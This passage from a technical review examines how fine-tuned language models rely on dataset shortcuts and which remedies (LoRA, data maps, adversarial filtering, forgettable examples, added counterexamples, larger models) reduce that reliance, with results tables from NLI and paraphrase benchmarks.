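Mateos Salles and colleagues conclude that higher ranks are more robust to a strong artifact. But a small number in this table does not necessarily mean that a model ignores the tokens. They appear in half of one class's test texts, about a quarter of all the texts, and always indicate the correct answer. If a model would get a share c of those texts right without the tokens and follows the tokens whenever they appear, its gain is

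¼ × (1 − c)

For c = 96%, this is only 1 point, even though the model follows the tokens every time. The Llama 3 result is therefore compatible with complete reliance on the tokens. The smallest model's 20-point gain is more informative, because it implies that the model got at most 19% of those texts right without the tokens. It had apparently learned to treat the absence of a date as a sign of the other class.

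Longer training removed most of the difference between ranks. When training was extended from 500 to 30,000 steps, the smallest model's gain fell from 20.1 to 5.3 points at rank 1 and from 7.0 to 4.3 points at rank 64. This fits the idea that a small module learns the easiest pattern first and the task later. Results on CommonSenseQA were less consistent. For the three-billion-parameter OpenELM model, the gain rose from 4.6 points at rank 1 to 8.8 at rank 64.

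*Annotation Entropy Predicts Per-Example Learning Dynamics in LoRA Fine-Tuning* (2026) also offers indirect evidence from SNLI. Loss on examples whose labels annotators disagreed about rose during LoRA training but fell during full fine-tuning. A low-rank module may fit typical examples in a way that worsens its predictions on these difficult ones. If the same happened with counterexamples to a shortcut, LoRA would increase reliance on artifacts. However, contested examples are often just ambiguous, and full fine-tuning may lower their loss by memorizing them.

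### A controlled comparison from 2026

Comparisons between LoRA and full fine-tuning often also vary the learning rate, model or amount of tuning. Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026) controlled for these differences in *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*. They trained two 400-million-parameter models, an encoder and a decoder (a model that generates text from left to right), to classify prompts as safe or unsafe. They trained most versions with 15 random seeds each.

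With standard learning rates, full fine-tuning beat LoRA by 2 to 3 points in-distribution when the models learned from labels alone. After a search for each method's best learning rate on the encoder, LoRA scored 84.4% and full fine-tuning 84.1%, so the original gap came from LoRA's learning rate.

The OOD tests used the standard rates. WildJailbreak contains artificial prompts, many designed to get around safety measures, and ToxicChat contains prompts from real users. The last column gives the share of harmless but harmful-looking OR-Bench prompts that a model wrongly flagged. OR-Bench resembles a challenge set, because a model that relied on alarming words alone would get these prompts wrong. The other columns give balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on safe and unsafe prompts.

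| Model and output | Training | In-distribution (%) | WildJailbreak (%) | ToxicChat (%) | Harmless prompts flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder, label | LoRA | 82.6 | 63.8 | 79.1 | 37.9 |
| Encoder, label | Full | 84.6 | 69.6 | 82.4 | 27.1 |
| Decoder, written verdict | LoRA | 78.7 | 55.7 | 76.8 | 66.0 |
| Decoder, written verdict | Full | 81.3 | 57.7 | 77.8 | 45.7 |
| Decoder, verdict and reason | LoRA | 82.7 | 69.0 | 84.5 | 29.1 |
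| Decoder, verdict and reason | Full | 82.6 | 68.7 | 86.3 | 34.2 |
| Ministral 3 8B, written verdict | None | 76.8 | 77.7 | 80.2 | 2.6 |

The results give no sign that freezing parameters protects against shortcuts. If it did, LoRA should have flagged fewer harmless prompts, but it flagged more in both comparisons without a written reason. A difference of about 10 points could be chance, since the standard deviation between seeds on this test reached 13 to 18 points. LoRA's poorly chosen learning rate may also explain part of the difference.

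Even if the two methods were equally accurate, they might not have learned the same thing. Shuttleworth and colleagues (2025), cited by Alderete and colleagues, found that LoRA adds new directions to the weight matrices that are almost unrelated to the pretrained ones, and that these new directions cause forgetting. Keeping the original parameters fixed therefore does not guarantee that the model keeps its original behaviour.

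Ministral, which received only instructions and no fine-tuning, did worse in-distribution than the trained models but much better on WildJailbreak and on harmless prompts. This agrees with the zero-shot results of Awadalla and colleagues. However, Ministral is about 20 times larger, comes from another model family and may have seen the test data in pretraining, so the lack of fine-tuning is not the only possible reason for its better results.

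Changing what the decoder learned to write had a larger effect than choosing between LoRA and full fine-tuning. Some versions learned to write a one-sentence explanation after each verdict, too late to influence it. Yet with LoRA, training with explanations reduced the share of harmless prompts the model flagged from 66.0% to 29.1% and raised its accuracy on WildJailbreak by 13 points.

When Alderete and colleagues replaced the explanations with one fixed sentence of similar length, the LoRA model still flagged 58.1% of harmless prompts. It flagged 40.7% when they used explanations written for other prompts with the same label. The benefit therefore came partly from matching each explanation to its prompt. The benefit may be smaller against a well-tuned baseline, since halving LoRA's learning rate raised the in-distribution accuracy of the version without explanations by 1.7 points.

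## Choosing a subset of the training data

Subsampling changes which examples the model trains on and leaves the model and its loss unchanged. In most training examples, the shortcut gives the correct label, and these examples are usually easy for a model. Dropping easy examples should therefore make the shortcut less predictive of the label.

The overlap shortcut in MNLI shows how selectively a method has to drop examples. McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 training pairs with full word overlap that follow the shortcut and 261 that contradict it, a ratio of 8.3 to 1. A random third of the data would contain about 719 and 87 of these pairs, so the ratio would not change. Keeping 20% of the pairs that follow the shortcut and 80% of the counterexamples would leave about 432 and 209, a ratio of 2 to 1. Reaching 1 to 1 while keeping every counterexample would require dropping 88% of the pairs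 that follow the shortcut.

The best-known selection methods estimate how difficult each example is for some model, rather than measuring word overlap, in the hope that counterexamples are among the difficult ones.

### Data maps

Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Cartography*, describe each training example by two statistics, collected while an ordinary model trains for E epochs (passes through the data). If p_e is the probability that the model gives to the correct label after epoch e, then

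confidence μ = (1/E) Σ_e p_e

variability σ = √[(1/E) Σ_e (p_e − μ)²]

Three invented examples show the regions of the resulting map.

| Region | p after epochs 1 to 5 | Confidence | Variability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to learn | 0.90, 0.95, 0.98, 0.98, 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.03 |
| Ambiguous | 0.05, 0.10, 0.30, 0.70, 0.90 | 0.41 | 0.34 |
| Hard to learn | 0.05, 0.10, 0.05, 0.15, 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.04 |

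"Ambiguous" here describes the model's behaviour, not the sentence. The category can also depend on when training stops. After three epochs, the middle example would have a confidence of 0.15 and a variability of 0.11, which would put it much closer to the hard region.

Swayamdipta and colleagues used RoBERTa-large to map four datasets: SNLI, MNLI, QNLI (deciding whether a sentence answers a question) and WinoGrande (filling a gap in a sentence with one of two nouns). They found that most examples were easy, then trained new RoBERTa-large models on one third of each dataset. The OOD tests include NLI Diagnostics, which covers a range of linguistic phenomena, and WSC, an older test similar to WinoGrande. Each cell gives in-distribution accuracy, then OOD accuracy.

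| Training data / OOD test | All data (%) | Random third (%) | Hardest third (%) | Most ambiguous third (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI / NLI Diagnostics | 92.0 / 61.8 | 91.3 / 60.4 | 91.8 / 62.0 | 92.2 / 63.5 |
| MNLI / NLI Diagnostics | 90.2 / 65.0 | 89.8 / 64.6 | 89.5 / 65.3 | 90.1 / 66.9 |
| QNLI / Adversarial SQuAD | 93.7 / 81.7 | 92.7 / 78.3 | 93.3 / 83.3 | 93.8 / 83.9 |
| WinoGrande / WSC | 79.7 / 86.0 | 73.3 / 85.6 | 77.9 / 87.2 | 78.7 / 87.6 |

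Training on the most ambiguous third of the data beat training on the full dataset by 1.6 to 2.2 points on every OOD test, and lowered in-distribution scores by at most 1 point. The SNLI and MNLI rows report the best of three seeds, so their gains are less certain. The other two rows are averages over three seeds, with small spreads.

It is less clear that these gains come from avoiding shortcuts. Only Adversarial SQuAD targets a particular shortcut. The part of NLI Diagnostics closest to HANS tests understanding of who did what to whom. On that part, the model trained on SNLI scored 67.9% with either the full data or the ambiguous third. For MNLI, training on the ambiguous third instead of the full data raised the score from 68.4% to 71.0%, but a random third gave 69.6%.

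Training can also fail when a small subset contains only ambiguous examples. When Swayamdipta and colleagues kept only the most ambiguous 17% of WinoGrande or less, the model never got above chance, although it could learn from random subsets of the same size. Replacing a tenth of the ambiguous 17% with easy examples made training work, but OOD accuracy was then no better than with a random subset.

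Many of the labels in the hard region are wrong. Swayamdipta and colleagues flipped 1% of the labels in WinoGrande, and those examples moved towards low confidence. They used this to train a simple error detector, which flagged about 15,000 of SNLI's roughly 500,000 examples. In a sample that two of the researchers relabelled, 76% of the flagged SNLI examples had a wrong label or no clear one, compared with 4% of the unflagged examples.

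### Adversarial filtering

AFLite, which *WinoGrande* (2019) introduced to build the dataset of that name, removes examples that a simple classifier can predict. Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, applied it to SNLI in these steps:

1. Fine-tune RoBERTa-large on a random tenth of the training data, and set that tenth aside.
2. Use the model to turn every remaining example into a vector.
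3. Split the remaining examples at random many times. Each time, train a linear classifier on one part and predict the labels of the other.
4. Give each example a predictability score, the share of these predictions that were correct.
5. Remove the examples with the highest scores and return to step 3. Stop when too few examples score above a threshold or the dataset reaches its target size.

Each example's score comes only from classifiers that were not trained on it, so an example can't look easy just because a model memorized it, as it can in a data map.

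Le Bras and colleagues then trained RoBERTa-large on all of SNLI, on the filtered third, and on a random third, with five seeds each. The table gives accuracy on the non-entailed half of HANS.

| Training data | Lexical overlap (%) | Subsequence (%) | Constituent (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of SNLI (550,000) | 88.4 ± 2.2 | 28.2 ± 3.4 | 21.7 ± 7.1 |
| Random subset (182,000) | 56.6 ± 14.7 | 19.6 ± 5.6 | 13.8 ± 2.9 |
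| AFLite subset (182,000) | 94.1 ± 3.5 | 46.3 ± 6.0 | 38.5 ± 15.2 |

Filtering raised average accuracy on the non-entailed half of HANS from 46.1% to 59.6%. If accuracy on the entailed half stayed the same, the gain on all of HANS would be 6.8 points. The gain would be smaller if the model had simply become more likely to answer "non-entailment", and results for one half cannot rule that out.

Results on other OOD tests improved less. On NLI Diagnostics and a set of stress tests, most differences between models trained on the filtered data and on the full data were within the spread across seeds, and accuracy on examples testing who did what to whom fell from 72.6% to 69.9%. Scores on the three rounds of Adversarial NLI rose by 6.6, 0.8 and 2.7 points, but only after further training on examples from each round.

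The best-known result from Le Bras and colleagues is a drop in SNLI accuracy from 92.6% to 62.6% after stricter filtering. They filtered the test items too, so the drop doesn't measure how much the method lowers in-distribution accuracy. Human accuracy also fell, from 88.1% to 77.8%, so AFLite evidently removes some examples that are easy for legitimate reasons. Swayamdipta and colleagues give a better estimate of the in-distribution loss. When they ran AFLite on WinoGrande, in-distribution accuracy fell by 2.9 points, from 79.7% to 76.8%, and accuracy on WSC rose by 0.6 points. Training on the ambiguous third of the data instead lowered in-distribution accuracy by 1.0 point and raised WSC accuracy by 1.6 points.

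Even the strict filter did not remove all the artifacts. A hypothesis-only RoBERTa scored 72.0% on the original SNLI and 48.5% on the filtered version, still well above the roughly 33% expected from guessing.

The benefit also seems to depend on good pretraining. Le Bras and colleagues trained an image recognition network on a filtered 40% of ImageNet and tested it on difficult photographs. It scored 10.4%, compared with 8.5% for training on a random 40% and 20.6% for training on the full dataset. The researchers point out that their image models, unlike RoBERTa, had no strong pretrained representation to start from.

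### Forgettable examples

A third method, from *Increasing Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Forgettable Examples* (Yaghoobzadeh, Mehri and colleagues, 2019), fine-tunes BERT on the full dataset for three epochs, then on only the "forgettable" examples for three more at a lower learning rate. An example is forgettable if a model gets it right at some point in training and wrong later, or never gets it right. The paper uses a weak model to find these examples.

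The main weak model averages the word vectors of each sentence and ignores word order. It reached 64.0% on MNLI and produced 63,390 forgettable examples, 16% of the training set. The known artifacts are weaker among these examples. Entailed pairs have more word overlap than other pairs in MNLI as a whole (0.33 against 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1), but less among the forgettable examples (0.26 against 0.30). Words such as "not" and "never" occur in 31.5% of contradictions and 10.4% of other pairs in the full data, but in 9.9% and 11.5% among the forgettable examples.

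The table shows what BERT-base learned from these examples with and without the first stage of training.

| Training of BERT-base | MNLI (%) | HANS (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All data | 84.4 ± 0.1 | 62.9 ± 1.5 |
| All data, then 63,390 random examples | 84.3 | 63.6 |
| All data, then 63,390 forgettable examples | 83.1 ± 0.3 | 70.5 ± 0.7 |
| Only 63,390 random examples | 79.9 ± 0.4 | 51.8 ± 0.2 |
| Only 63,390 forgettable examples | 68.2 ± 0.8 | 55.4 ± 1.4 |

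The second stage raised accuracy on HANS by 7.6 points and lowered it on MNLI by 1.3. Training on the same number of random examples made almost no difference, so extra training does not explain the change. Without the first stage, however, the forgettable examples were a poor training set. BERT's own forgettable examples were even worse, and a model trained on those 17,748 examples alone scored 49.6% on MNLI and 37.9% on HANS.

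Like upweighting counterexamples, the method changes how much each example counts and never discards the easy ones. The second stage may mostly correct the model's threshold for answering "entailment". Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues found that ordinary BERT could already separate the two halves of HANS fairly well, but only if the probability threshold for answering "entailment" was set very high. After the second stage, the best threshold was close to the usual 50%. This agrees with evidence from last-layer retraining that ordinary BERT already has some of the features it needs.

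The gains extended to other tasks. On PAWS, BERT-base improved from 34.5% to 48.8%, still no better than chance, while its accuracy on the Quora question pairs fell from 90.9% to 89.0%. XLNet-large, a stronger pretrained model, improved from 48.4% to 65.2% on PAWS and from about 76% to 83.1% on HANS. In fact checking, BERT-base gained 2 to 3 points on two challenge sets and 1 point on in-distribution data.

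Performance did not improve on the stress tests, Adversarial NLI or the hard MNLI items that a hypothesis-only classifier gets wrong. Accuracy on the hard items rose, from 76.5% to 78.0%, only when Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues used a hypothesis-only model to find the forgettable examples. The method doesn't require anyone to describe the shortcut, but the choice of weak model still determines which shortcut it works against.

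### How much depends on a few hundred examples

Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, tested whether pretrained models improve on challenge sets because of counterexamples. They counted 727 non-entailed pairs in MNLI whose premise contains every word of the hypothesis. McCoy and colleagues counted 261, presumably because the two teams matched words differently, but even 727 is only 0.2% of the training data. About 85% of the 727 resemble the lexical overlap items in HANS, leaving only about 110 for the other two heuristics, which may be why models so often do worse on those.

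In their main experiment, Tu and colleagues removed increasing numbers of the non-entailed training pairs with the most overlap and retrained the models. Accuracy on HANS fell steadily, but not when they removed equal numbers of random examples. At the largest removal, apparently 6.4% of the training data or about 25,000 pairs, most of the pretrained models were close to chance, as was a BERT model with no pretraining. Only 727 pairs have full overlap, so most of the 25,000 must have had partial overlap, and models seem to learn from these near-counterexamples too.

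A second experiment removed far fewer examples. Tu and colleagues trained BERT-base to recognize duplicate questions, using the Quora data together with MNLI, SNLI and HANS. Adding the three NLI datasets raised its accuracy on PAWS from 36.1% to 45.9%. They then removed examples from either the Quora data or MNLI, averaging the results of five runs each time.

| Removed from training | Accuracy on PAWS (%) |
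|---|---|
| Nothing | 45.9 |
| 228 random Quora pairs | 44.3 |
| 228 Quora counterexamples | 38.2 |
| 727 random MNLI pairs | 45.0 |
| 727 MNLI counterexamples | 44.3 |

Removing 228 of about 364,000 Quora pairs eliminated most of the gain from the additional datasets and left in-distribution accuracy at 91.3%. The additional datasets had apparently helped BERT learn from counterexamples already in the Quora data rather than replacing them. Tu and colleagues conclude that neither pretraining nor additional tasks let a model extrapolate to patterns missing from its training data.

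They also found that counterexamples take longer to learn. BERT-base's overall accuracy on MNLI stopped improving around the fifth epoch, but its accuracy on non-entailed pairs with at least 80% overlap kept rising until about the tenth. Training that stops when overall accuracy levels off will therefore end before the model has learned what it can from these pairs.

The number of counterexamples a model needs depends on the pattern, so a few hundred may be enough for HANS but far too few for PAWS. When Tu and colleagues trained models on about 12,000 examples from each challenge set, the models quickly reached 100% on HANS but improved slowly on PAWS and struggled to reach 90%. HANS comes from a few templates and averages 9.2 words per sentence, while PAWS averages 20.7 and has more complex syntax.

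### Why a good subset is hard to find

These results explain why models trained on random subsets, which contain fewer counterexamples, do badly on HANS. In the AFLite experiments, reducing SNLI to a random third lowered accuracy on the non-entailed lexical overlap items from 88.4% to 56.6%. The diverse K-means subsets of Bhargava and colleagues did not help much either, probably because a counterexample to the overlap shortcut can closely resemble an entailed pair.

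Counterexamples are also so rare that other difficult examples far outnumber them. Even if a third of MNLI, about 131,000 examples, included all 727 counterexamples, they would make up less than 0.6% of it. If Swayamdipta and colleagues' error detector flagged MNLI examples at the same rate as in SNLI and was right as often, it would find roughly 9,000 with doubtful labels, about 12 for every counterexample. A data map alone cannot reliably distinguish counterexamples from examples with doubtful labels.

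The right amount of data is also hard to guess. Bhargava and colleagues found that training RoBERTa-large on about 25% of MNLI, chosen with data maps, gave good results on both MNLI and HANS, but adding another 13% ruined the result on HANS. They found no such subset for BERT-base. Knowing where to stop required testing on HANS.

### Should a dataset be balanced at all?

Selection methods remove some artifacts and leave others, which raises the question of how far a dataset should go. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, take the strictest position. They argue that in a language understanding task, no single feature should carry any information about the label:

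p(y | x_i) = 1 / (number of labels), for every feature x_i and label y

This applies even to words whose meaning seems relevant. "Amazing" is more common in positive film reviews, but it also occurs in sarcastic and negated sentences, so a competent reader would not judge a review positive from that word alone.

Real datasets almost inevitably break this rule. Gardner and colleagues model human bias as a person who starts from balanced data and discards a negative example containing "amazing" with probability r. The share of positive labels among the remaining examples with that word is then

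p = 1 / (2 − r)

At r = 0.1, this is 52.6% instead of 50%. Collecting more data from the same people does not bring the share back to 50%, but it does make the bias easier to detect. The test statistic is

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

where p̂ is the observed share, p₀ the unbiased share and n the number of examples with the word. With a share of 52.6%, z is only 0.5 for 100 examples but 5.3 for 10,000. The second value is significant even after a strict correction for testing 28,000 words, the size of SNLI's vocabulary.

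Gardner and colleagues found a very large number of such words in SNLI, including "for" and "to" as signs of a neutral label. To see whether a model used them, they took an ALBERT model trained on SNLI and gave it one-word inputs. Words with a strong statistical link to a label raised that label's predicted probability by 8 to 15 percentage points more than words with a weak link. One-word inputs are very unlike real sentence pairs, so this doesn't show how much the words matter in practice.

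Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022) accept that single words can mislead a model, but argue in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* that balancing them across labels is not enough, because combinations of words can mislead too. In their toy dataset, "very good" and "not bad" are positive, while "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word is equally common with both labels, yet a model can memorize the four phrases and then misread "not very good". Balancing pairs as well would require each phrase to appear with the opposite label too, and then nothing in the data would predict sentiment. Balancing every combination of words in a dataset would likewise remove everything a model could learn from it.

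They also think full balancing would be undesirable even if it were possible. People are usually happy to receive a gift, so a reader who knows nothing else about a situation should assume the recipient is happy. This assumption is sometimes wrong, which makes it spurious by Gardner and colleagues' standard, but understanding language depends on many such assumptions.

The two positions concern different goals, so they conflict less than they seem to. Gardner and colleagues want to know whether a machine understands language, and they concede that "amazing" is a useful clue for someone who only wants to classify reviews accurately. Schwartz and Stanovsky grant that partial balancing can improve generalization. Their argument counts against expecting ever stricter filtering to remove every shortcut, but not against AFLite or data maps as people have used them, since these leave much of the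 signal in place.

Schwartz and Stanovsky add that stricter filtering has led to an arms race. On HellaSwag, a filtered test of common sense, accuracy rose from 47% to 93% within a year or two as models grew. They take such results as a sign that larger models find subtler correlations, but real progress on the task could produce the same scores.

Experiments by Tu and colleagues suggest that the subset may not need to be balanced. Counterexamples made up less than 1% of their training data, and pretrained models still learned from them. For a known shortcut, having enough varied counterexamples may matter more than having as many of them as examples that follow the shortcut.

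### Adding examples instead

If a dataset has too few counterexamples, adding some is more direct than discarding other data, and it avoids the in-distribution losses that come from training on less. McCoy and colleagues' addition of HANS-style pairs to MNLI is the extreme case, because those pairs closely resemble the test, but the new examples don't have to. Bhargava and colleagues cite Min and colleagues (2020), who improved results on HANS by adding syntactically transformed versions of MNLI sentences. Min and colleagues' explanation is that BERT learns a good deal about syntax in pretraining but has no strong tendency to use it for NLI until it is trained on such examples.

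Adding ordinary data from other tasks requires no knowledge of the shortcut. When Tu and colleagues trained BERT-base on MNLI together with SNLI, Quora and PAWS, its HANS accuracy rose from 62.5% to 68.2%, while its MNLI accuracy fell by 0.8 points. Leaving out Quora lowered HANS accuracy by 5.0 points, while leaving out SNLI lowered it by only 1.3. This could be because SNLI mostly repeats MNLI's artifacts, though scores varied too much between runs to rank the datasets with confidence. RoBERTa-base did not improve on HANS (74.1% before and 72.8% after), but it gained 9 points on PAWS when Quora was the main task.

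Adding targeted examples takes more planning, because someone has to know the shortcut, write or generate pairs that contradict it, and decide how many to add. The slow progress on PAWS suggests that complex patterns could require thousands of pairs.

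## Model size in fine-tuned models

Adding targeted examples works only if someone already knows the shortcut. Using a larger model requires no such knowledge and no change to the data or the loss, so it would be the most convenient remedy if it worked reliably. But experiments on fine-tuned models seem to conflict. A larger model almost stops using word overlap in some experiments, while in others larger models are no more robust than smaller ones, or even less robust.

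### Size and word overlap

Bandel and colleagues provide the best evidence that size helps. They fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa models of several sizes on MNLI and tested them on the lexical overlap items of HANS. They trained each model six times, with different seeds and two learning rates, and reported the median. The table gives accuracy on items where the overlap rule is right, accuracy on items where it is wrong, and the difference between the two, called the heuristic gap.

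| Model | One epoch: right / wrong (%) | Gap (points) | Six epochs: right / wrong (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-tiny | 99.9 / 0.2 | 99.7 | 97.6 / 2.7 | 94.9 |
| BERT-mini | 95.1 / 3.8 | 91.3 | 63.7 / 35.3 | 28.4 |
| BERT-medium | 84.6 / 13.4 | 71.2 | 70.8 / 33.7 | 37.1 |
| BERT-base | 97.3 / 3.6 | 93.7 | 62.0 / 43.5 | 18.5 |
| BERT-large | 91.1 / 27.6 | 63.5 | 82.6 / 68.0 | 14.6 |
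| RoBERTa-base | 99.4 / 9.7 | 89.7 | 98.0 / 76.8 | 21.2 |
| RoBERTa-large | 99.8 / 81.4 | 18.4 | 99.6 / 92.4 | 4.2 |

In both families, the large model had a smaller gap than the base model at both stages. RoBERTa-large nearly solved this part of HANS, with a median accuracy of 96%.

Below BERT-large, the gap does not shrink steadily as model size increases. BERT-medium had a smaller gap than BERT-base after one epoch, and BERT-mini had a smaller gap than BERT-medium after six. The second reversal may be a mistake in the published table, because the changes in gap it lists match the scores only if the mini and medium scores are swapped at one of the two stages.

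These reversals matter little, because none of the smaller models learned a good alternative to the overlap rule. Averaged over the two halves, every BERT model up to BERT-base scored between 49% and 53% at both stages. Bhargava and colleagues also found near-chance HANS scores for models up to BERT-medium.

The gap reflects little of the benefit of BERT-large's greater size. After six epochs, its gap was only 3.9 points smaller than that of BERT-base, which could easily be due to chance, given how much these scores vary between seeds. But its average accuracy was about 75%, compared with about 53% for BERT-base. Unlike BERT-base, BERT-large had partly replaced the overlap rule with a better one.

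### Longer training did much of the work

Training BERT-base for six epochs instead of one reduced the gap by 75 points. Switching to BERT-large and still training for one epoch reduced it by only 30. For RoBERTa, the two changes were about equally effective. RoBERTa-base had a gap of 21.2 points after six epochs, close to the 18.4 points of RoBERTa-large after one.

This comparison may exaggerate the benefit of longer training. The one-epoch models appear to be checkpoints from six-epoch runs in which the learning rate fell gradually to zero, so the rate would still have been close to its maximum after one epoch. The gap might have been smaller if the one-epoch models had come from runs planned to end after one epoch.

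Accuracy on the MNLI development set barely reflected these changes. After one epoch, RoBERTa-large scored 87.8% and RoBERTa-base 85.9%, although their gaps differed by 71 points. Training BERT-large for five more epochs raised its development accuracy by 0.9 points and reduced its gap by 49 points.

The development set contains too few counterexamples to the overlap rule to show much about how models handle them. If counterexamples are as rare there as in the training data (261 or 727 pairs, depending on the count), they make up only 7 to 18 of the 9,815 development pairs. Getting all of them right instead of all wrong would raise a model's accuracy by at most 0.2 points.

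This may be why early stopping lowered BERT-base's HANS score so much in the focal loss experiments. Bandel and colleagues recommend comparing new debiasing methods against large, sufficiently trained models. Many published gains over BERT-base do not meet that standard.

### A possible cause in pretraining

Tu and colleagues attributed models' success on HANS to what they learn from a few counterexamples. Bandel and colleagues suspect that larger models already have this ability from pretraining. To test this, they took 3,000 sentences from Wikipedia articles written after the models had been trained. They ranked the sentences by the probability three GPT-2 models assigned them, then tested BERT and RoBERTa on the most and least probable fifths.

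They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. For BERT and RoBERTa, one hides each word in turn and records the probability p_i that the model gives to the correct word. Over n words,

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ log p_i)

A model that always gave the correct word a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10.

| Model | Probable sentences | Improbable sentences |
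|---|---|---|
| BERT-tiny | 13.9 | 75.6 |
| BERT-mini | 5.6 | 31.7 |
| BERT-medium | 3.2 | 16.0 |
| BERT-base | 2.5 | 11.2 |
| BERT-large | 2.4 | 9.5 |
| RoBERTa-base | 2.4 | 14.1 |
| RoBERTa-large | 2.2 | 9.4 |

From BERT-base to BERT-large, perplexity fell by 4% on probable sentences and 15% on improbable ones. For RoBERTa, it fell by 8% and 33%. Larger models thus seem to improve mainly on unusual text, which includes counterexamples.

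The evidence is weaker than it looks from these percentages. Perplexity cannot fall below 1, which leaves less room for improvement on easy sentences. Perplexity is the exponential of average log loss, and measured by log loss, the improvements are about 4% and 7% for BERT and 10% and 15% for RoBERTa. The pattern is also absent at the small end of the range, where perplexity fell by almost 60% on both kinds of sentence from BERT-tiny to BERT-mini.

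An unusual sentence in an encyclopedia also differs from a counterexample, which may pair ordinary words with an unexpected label. For example, "The doctors visited the lawyer" is not hard to predict word by word. The experiment shows that larger models handle rare text better, but not that this is why they do better on HANS.

### Paraphrases and questions

Bandel and colleagues say that larger models did consistently better across tasks, but their results for paraphrase detection do not support this. For that task, they trained models on Quora Question Pairs and tested them on PAWS.

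They also built ALSQA, a small question-answering test, by having crowdworkers rewrite 365 questions to use more of the passage's words. About half of the questions have no answer in the passage, and a model that relies on word overlap will treat these as answerable. ELECTRA, in the table below, is an encoder pretrained to detect replaced words.

| Heuristic gap (points) | Base, one epoch | Large, one epoch | Base, six epochs | Large, six epochs |
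|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAWS, RoBERTa | 84.4 | 76.0 | 68.2 | 70.9 |
| PAWS, ELECTRA | 71.8 | 74.5 | 54.4 | 51.7 |
| ALSQA, ELECTRA | 37.1 | 18.1 | 35.9 | 18.8 |

On PAWS, the large model had the smaller gap in two comparisons and the larger in the other two. Three of the four differences are under 3 points, which is too small to interpret on a test of 677 pairs.

Even the best model, ELECTRA-large after six epochs, got only 56.6% of all pairs right and 42.0% of the non-duplicates. A model that always answered "not a duplicate" would have scored higher overall, because about 72% of the pairs are not duplicates.

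On ALSQA, by contrast, the larger model halved the gap, while longer training made almost no difference. This time, accuracy on the development set also improved, from 83.5% with ELECTRA-base to 90.3% with ELECTRA-large after one epoch.

RoBERTa's gap even grew slightly with longer training when models had to mark the answer in the passage instead of only saying whether there was one. For the large model, it rose from 11.2 to 13.8 points. Bandel and colleagues suggest that some models learn the overlap rule and begin to unlearn it within the first epoch, before the first measurement. They found some sign of this in ELECTRA-large, whose gap on the simpler task was about 4 points higher halfway through the first epoch than at the end of training.

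The difference between HANS and PAWS fits Tu and colleagues' finding that PAWS takes far more counterexamples to learn. A larger model may make better use of the counterexamples in its training data, but that will not help much if there are far too few.

### Natural changes in the data

Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, reached a less favourable conclusion about size. They trained models on one kind of text, such as short reviews by film critics, and measured how much the score dropped on another, such as long reviews by ordinary viewers. In image recognition, larger models had shown smaller drops, but larger BERT and ALBERT models did not.

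The table gives some of their results for BERT. The scores are accuracy, except for the news questions, which are scored by exact match with the correct answer, and sentence similarity, which is scored by correlation with human ratings, multiplied by 100. A negative drop means the model did better on the new data.

| Training data → test data | BERT-base, OOD score | Drop | BERT-large, OOD score | Drop |
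|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critics' reviews → viewers' reviews | 87.5 | 4.4 | 88.3 | 5.3 |
| Viewers' reviews → critics' reviews | 87.6 | 4.3 | 88.6 | 4.3 |
| MNLI telephone calls → letters | 82.3 | −0.9 | 85.1 | −1.0 |
| MNLI telephone calls → face-to-face talk | 80.8 | 0.7 | 83.2 | 0.8 |
| CNN questions → Daily Mail questions | 46.7 | 6.6 | 59.8 | 7.4 |
| Similarity of headlines → news sentences | 69.9 | 17.1 | 63.6 | 24.7 |

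BERT-large's scores usually dropped by the same amount or slightly more, but it still scored higher on the new data in five of these six rows. Across all 22 pairs of datasets with published scores for both models, it scored higher out-of-distribution in 15. Five of the seven exceptions are pairs of restaurant-review types, where the models' scores differed only slightly, and the other two are sentence-similarity pairs. Hendrycks and colleagues do not report how much scores varied across runs, so small differences in either direction mean little.

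The claim that larger models are not necessarily more robust is therefore correct when robustness means a smaller drop in performance from in-distribution to out-of-distribution data. But it is a poor reason to choose a smaller model, which is usually less accurate on both. The distinction between accuracy and the size of the drop also explains why Awadalla and colleagues found model size only weakly related to effective robustness.

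Pretraining had a clearer effect on the drop. RoBERTa-large is about as large as BERT-large but had more pretraining data. It lost 2.8 points from critics' to viewers' reviews, compared with 5.3 for BERT-large, and 15.8 points from headlines to news sentences, compared with 24.7 for BERT-large. From CNN to Daily Mail questions, it gained 0.7 points, while BERT-large lost 7.4.

Hendrycks and colleagues point out that the amount of training data cannot fully explain robustness. BERT learned from roughly 3 billion words or pieces of words. GloVe, an older set of word vectors, used about 840 billion, but models built on it were generally much less robust.

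None of these tests targets a particular shortcut. The genres of MNLI also share most of their artifacts, so a model could rely heavily on word overlap or negation words and still be as accurate on letters as on telephone calls. These results therefore do not conflict with the large improvement on HANS.

### How a larger model could do worse

A larger model can also memorize more, which could make it worse on counterexamples. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020) studies this problem in overparameterized models, which have enough parameters to fit every training example.

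Part of the paper's theory uses a simple setting with a core feature, which reflects the task, and a spurious feature. The spurious feature predicts the correct label in a share p of the examples and the wrong label in the rest. Training multiplies the loss by 1/p for the first group and by 1/(1 − p) for the second, so that both groups count equally. With unlimited data, the best linear classifier in this setting ignores the spurious feature.

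A model that can memorize its training data may not find that solution. Suppose a shortcut gives the wrong label in 20 of 1,000 training examples, while a genuine but noisy cue gives the wrong label in 10% of each group.

| Rule | Errors on 980 regular examples | Errors on 20 counterexamples | Accuracy if both groups count equally (%) | Exceptions to memorize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 0 | 20 | 50 | 20 |
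| Genuine cue | 98 | 2 | 90 | 100 |

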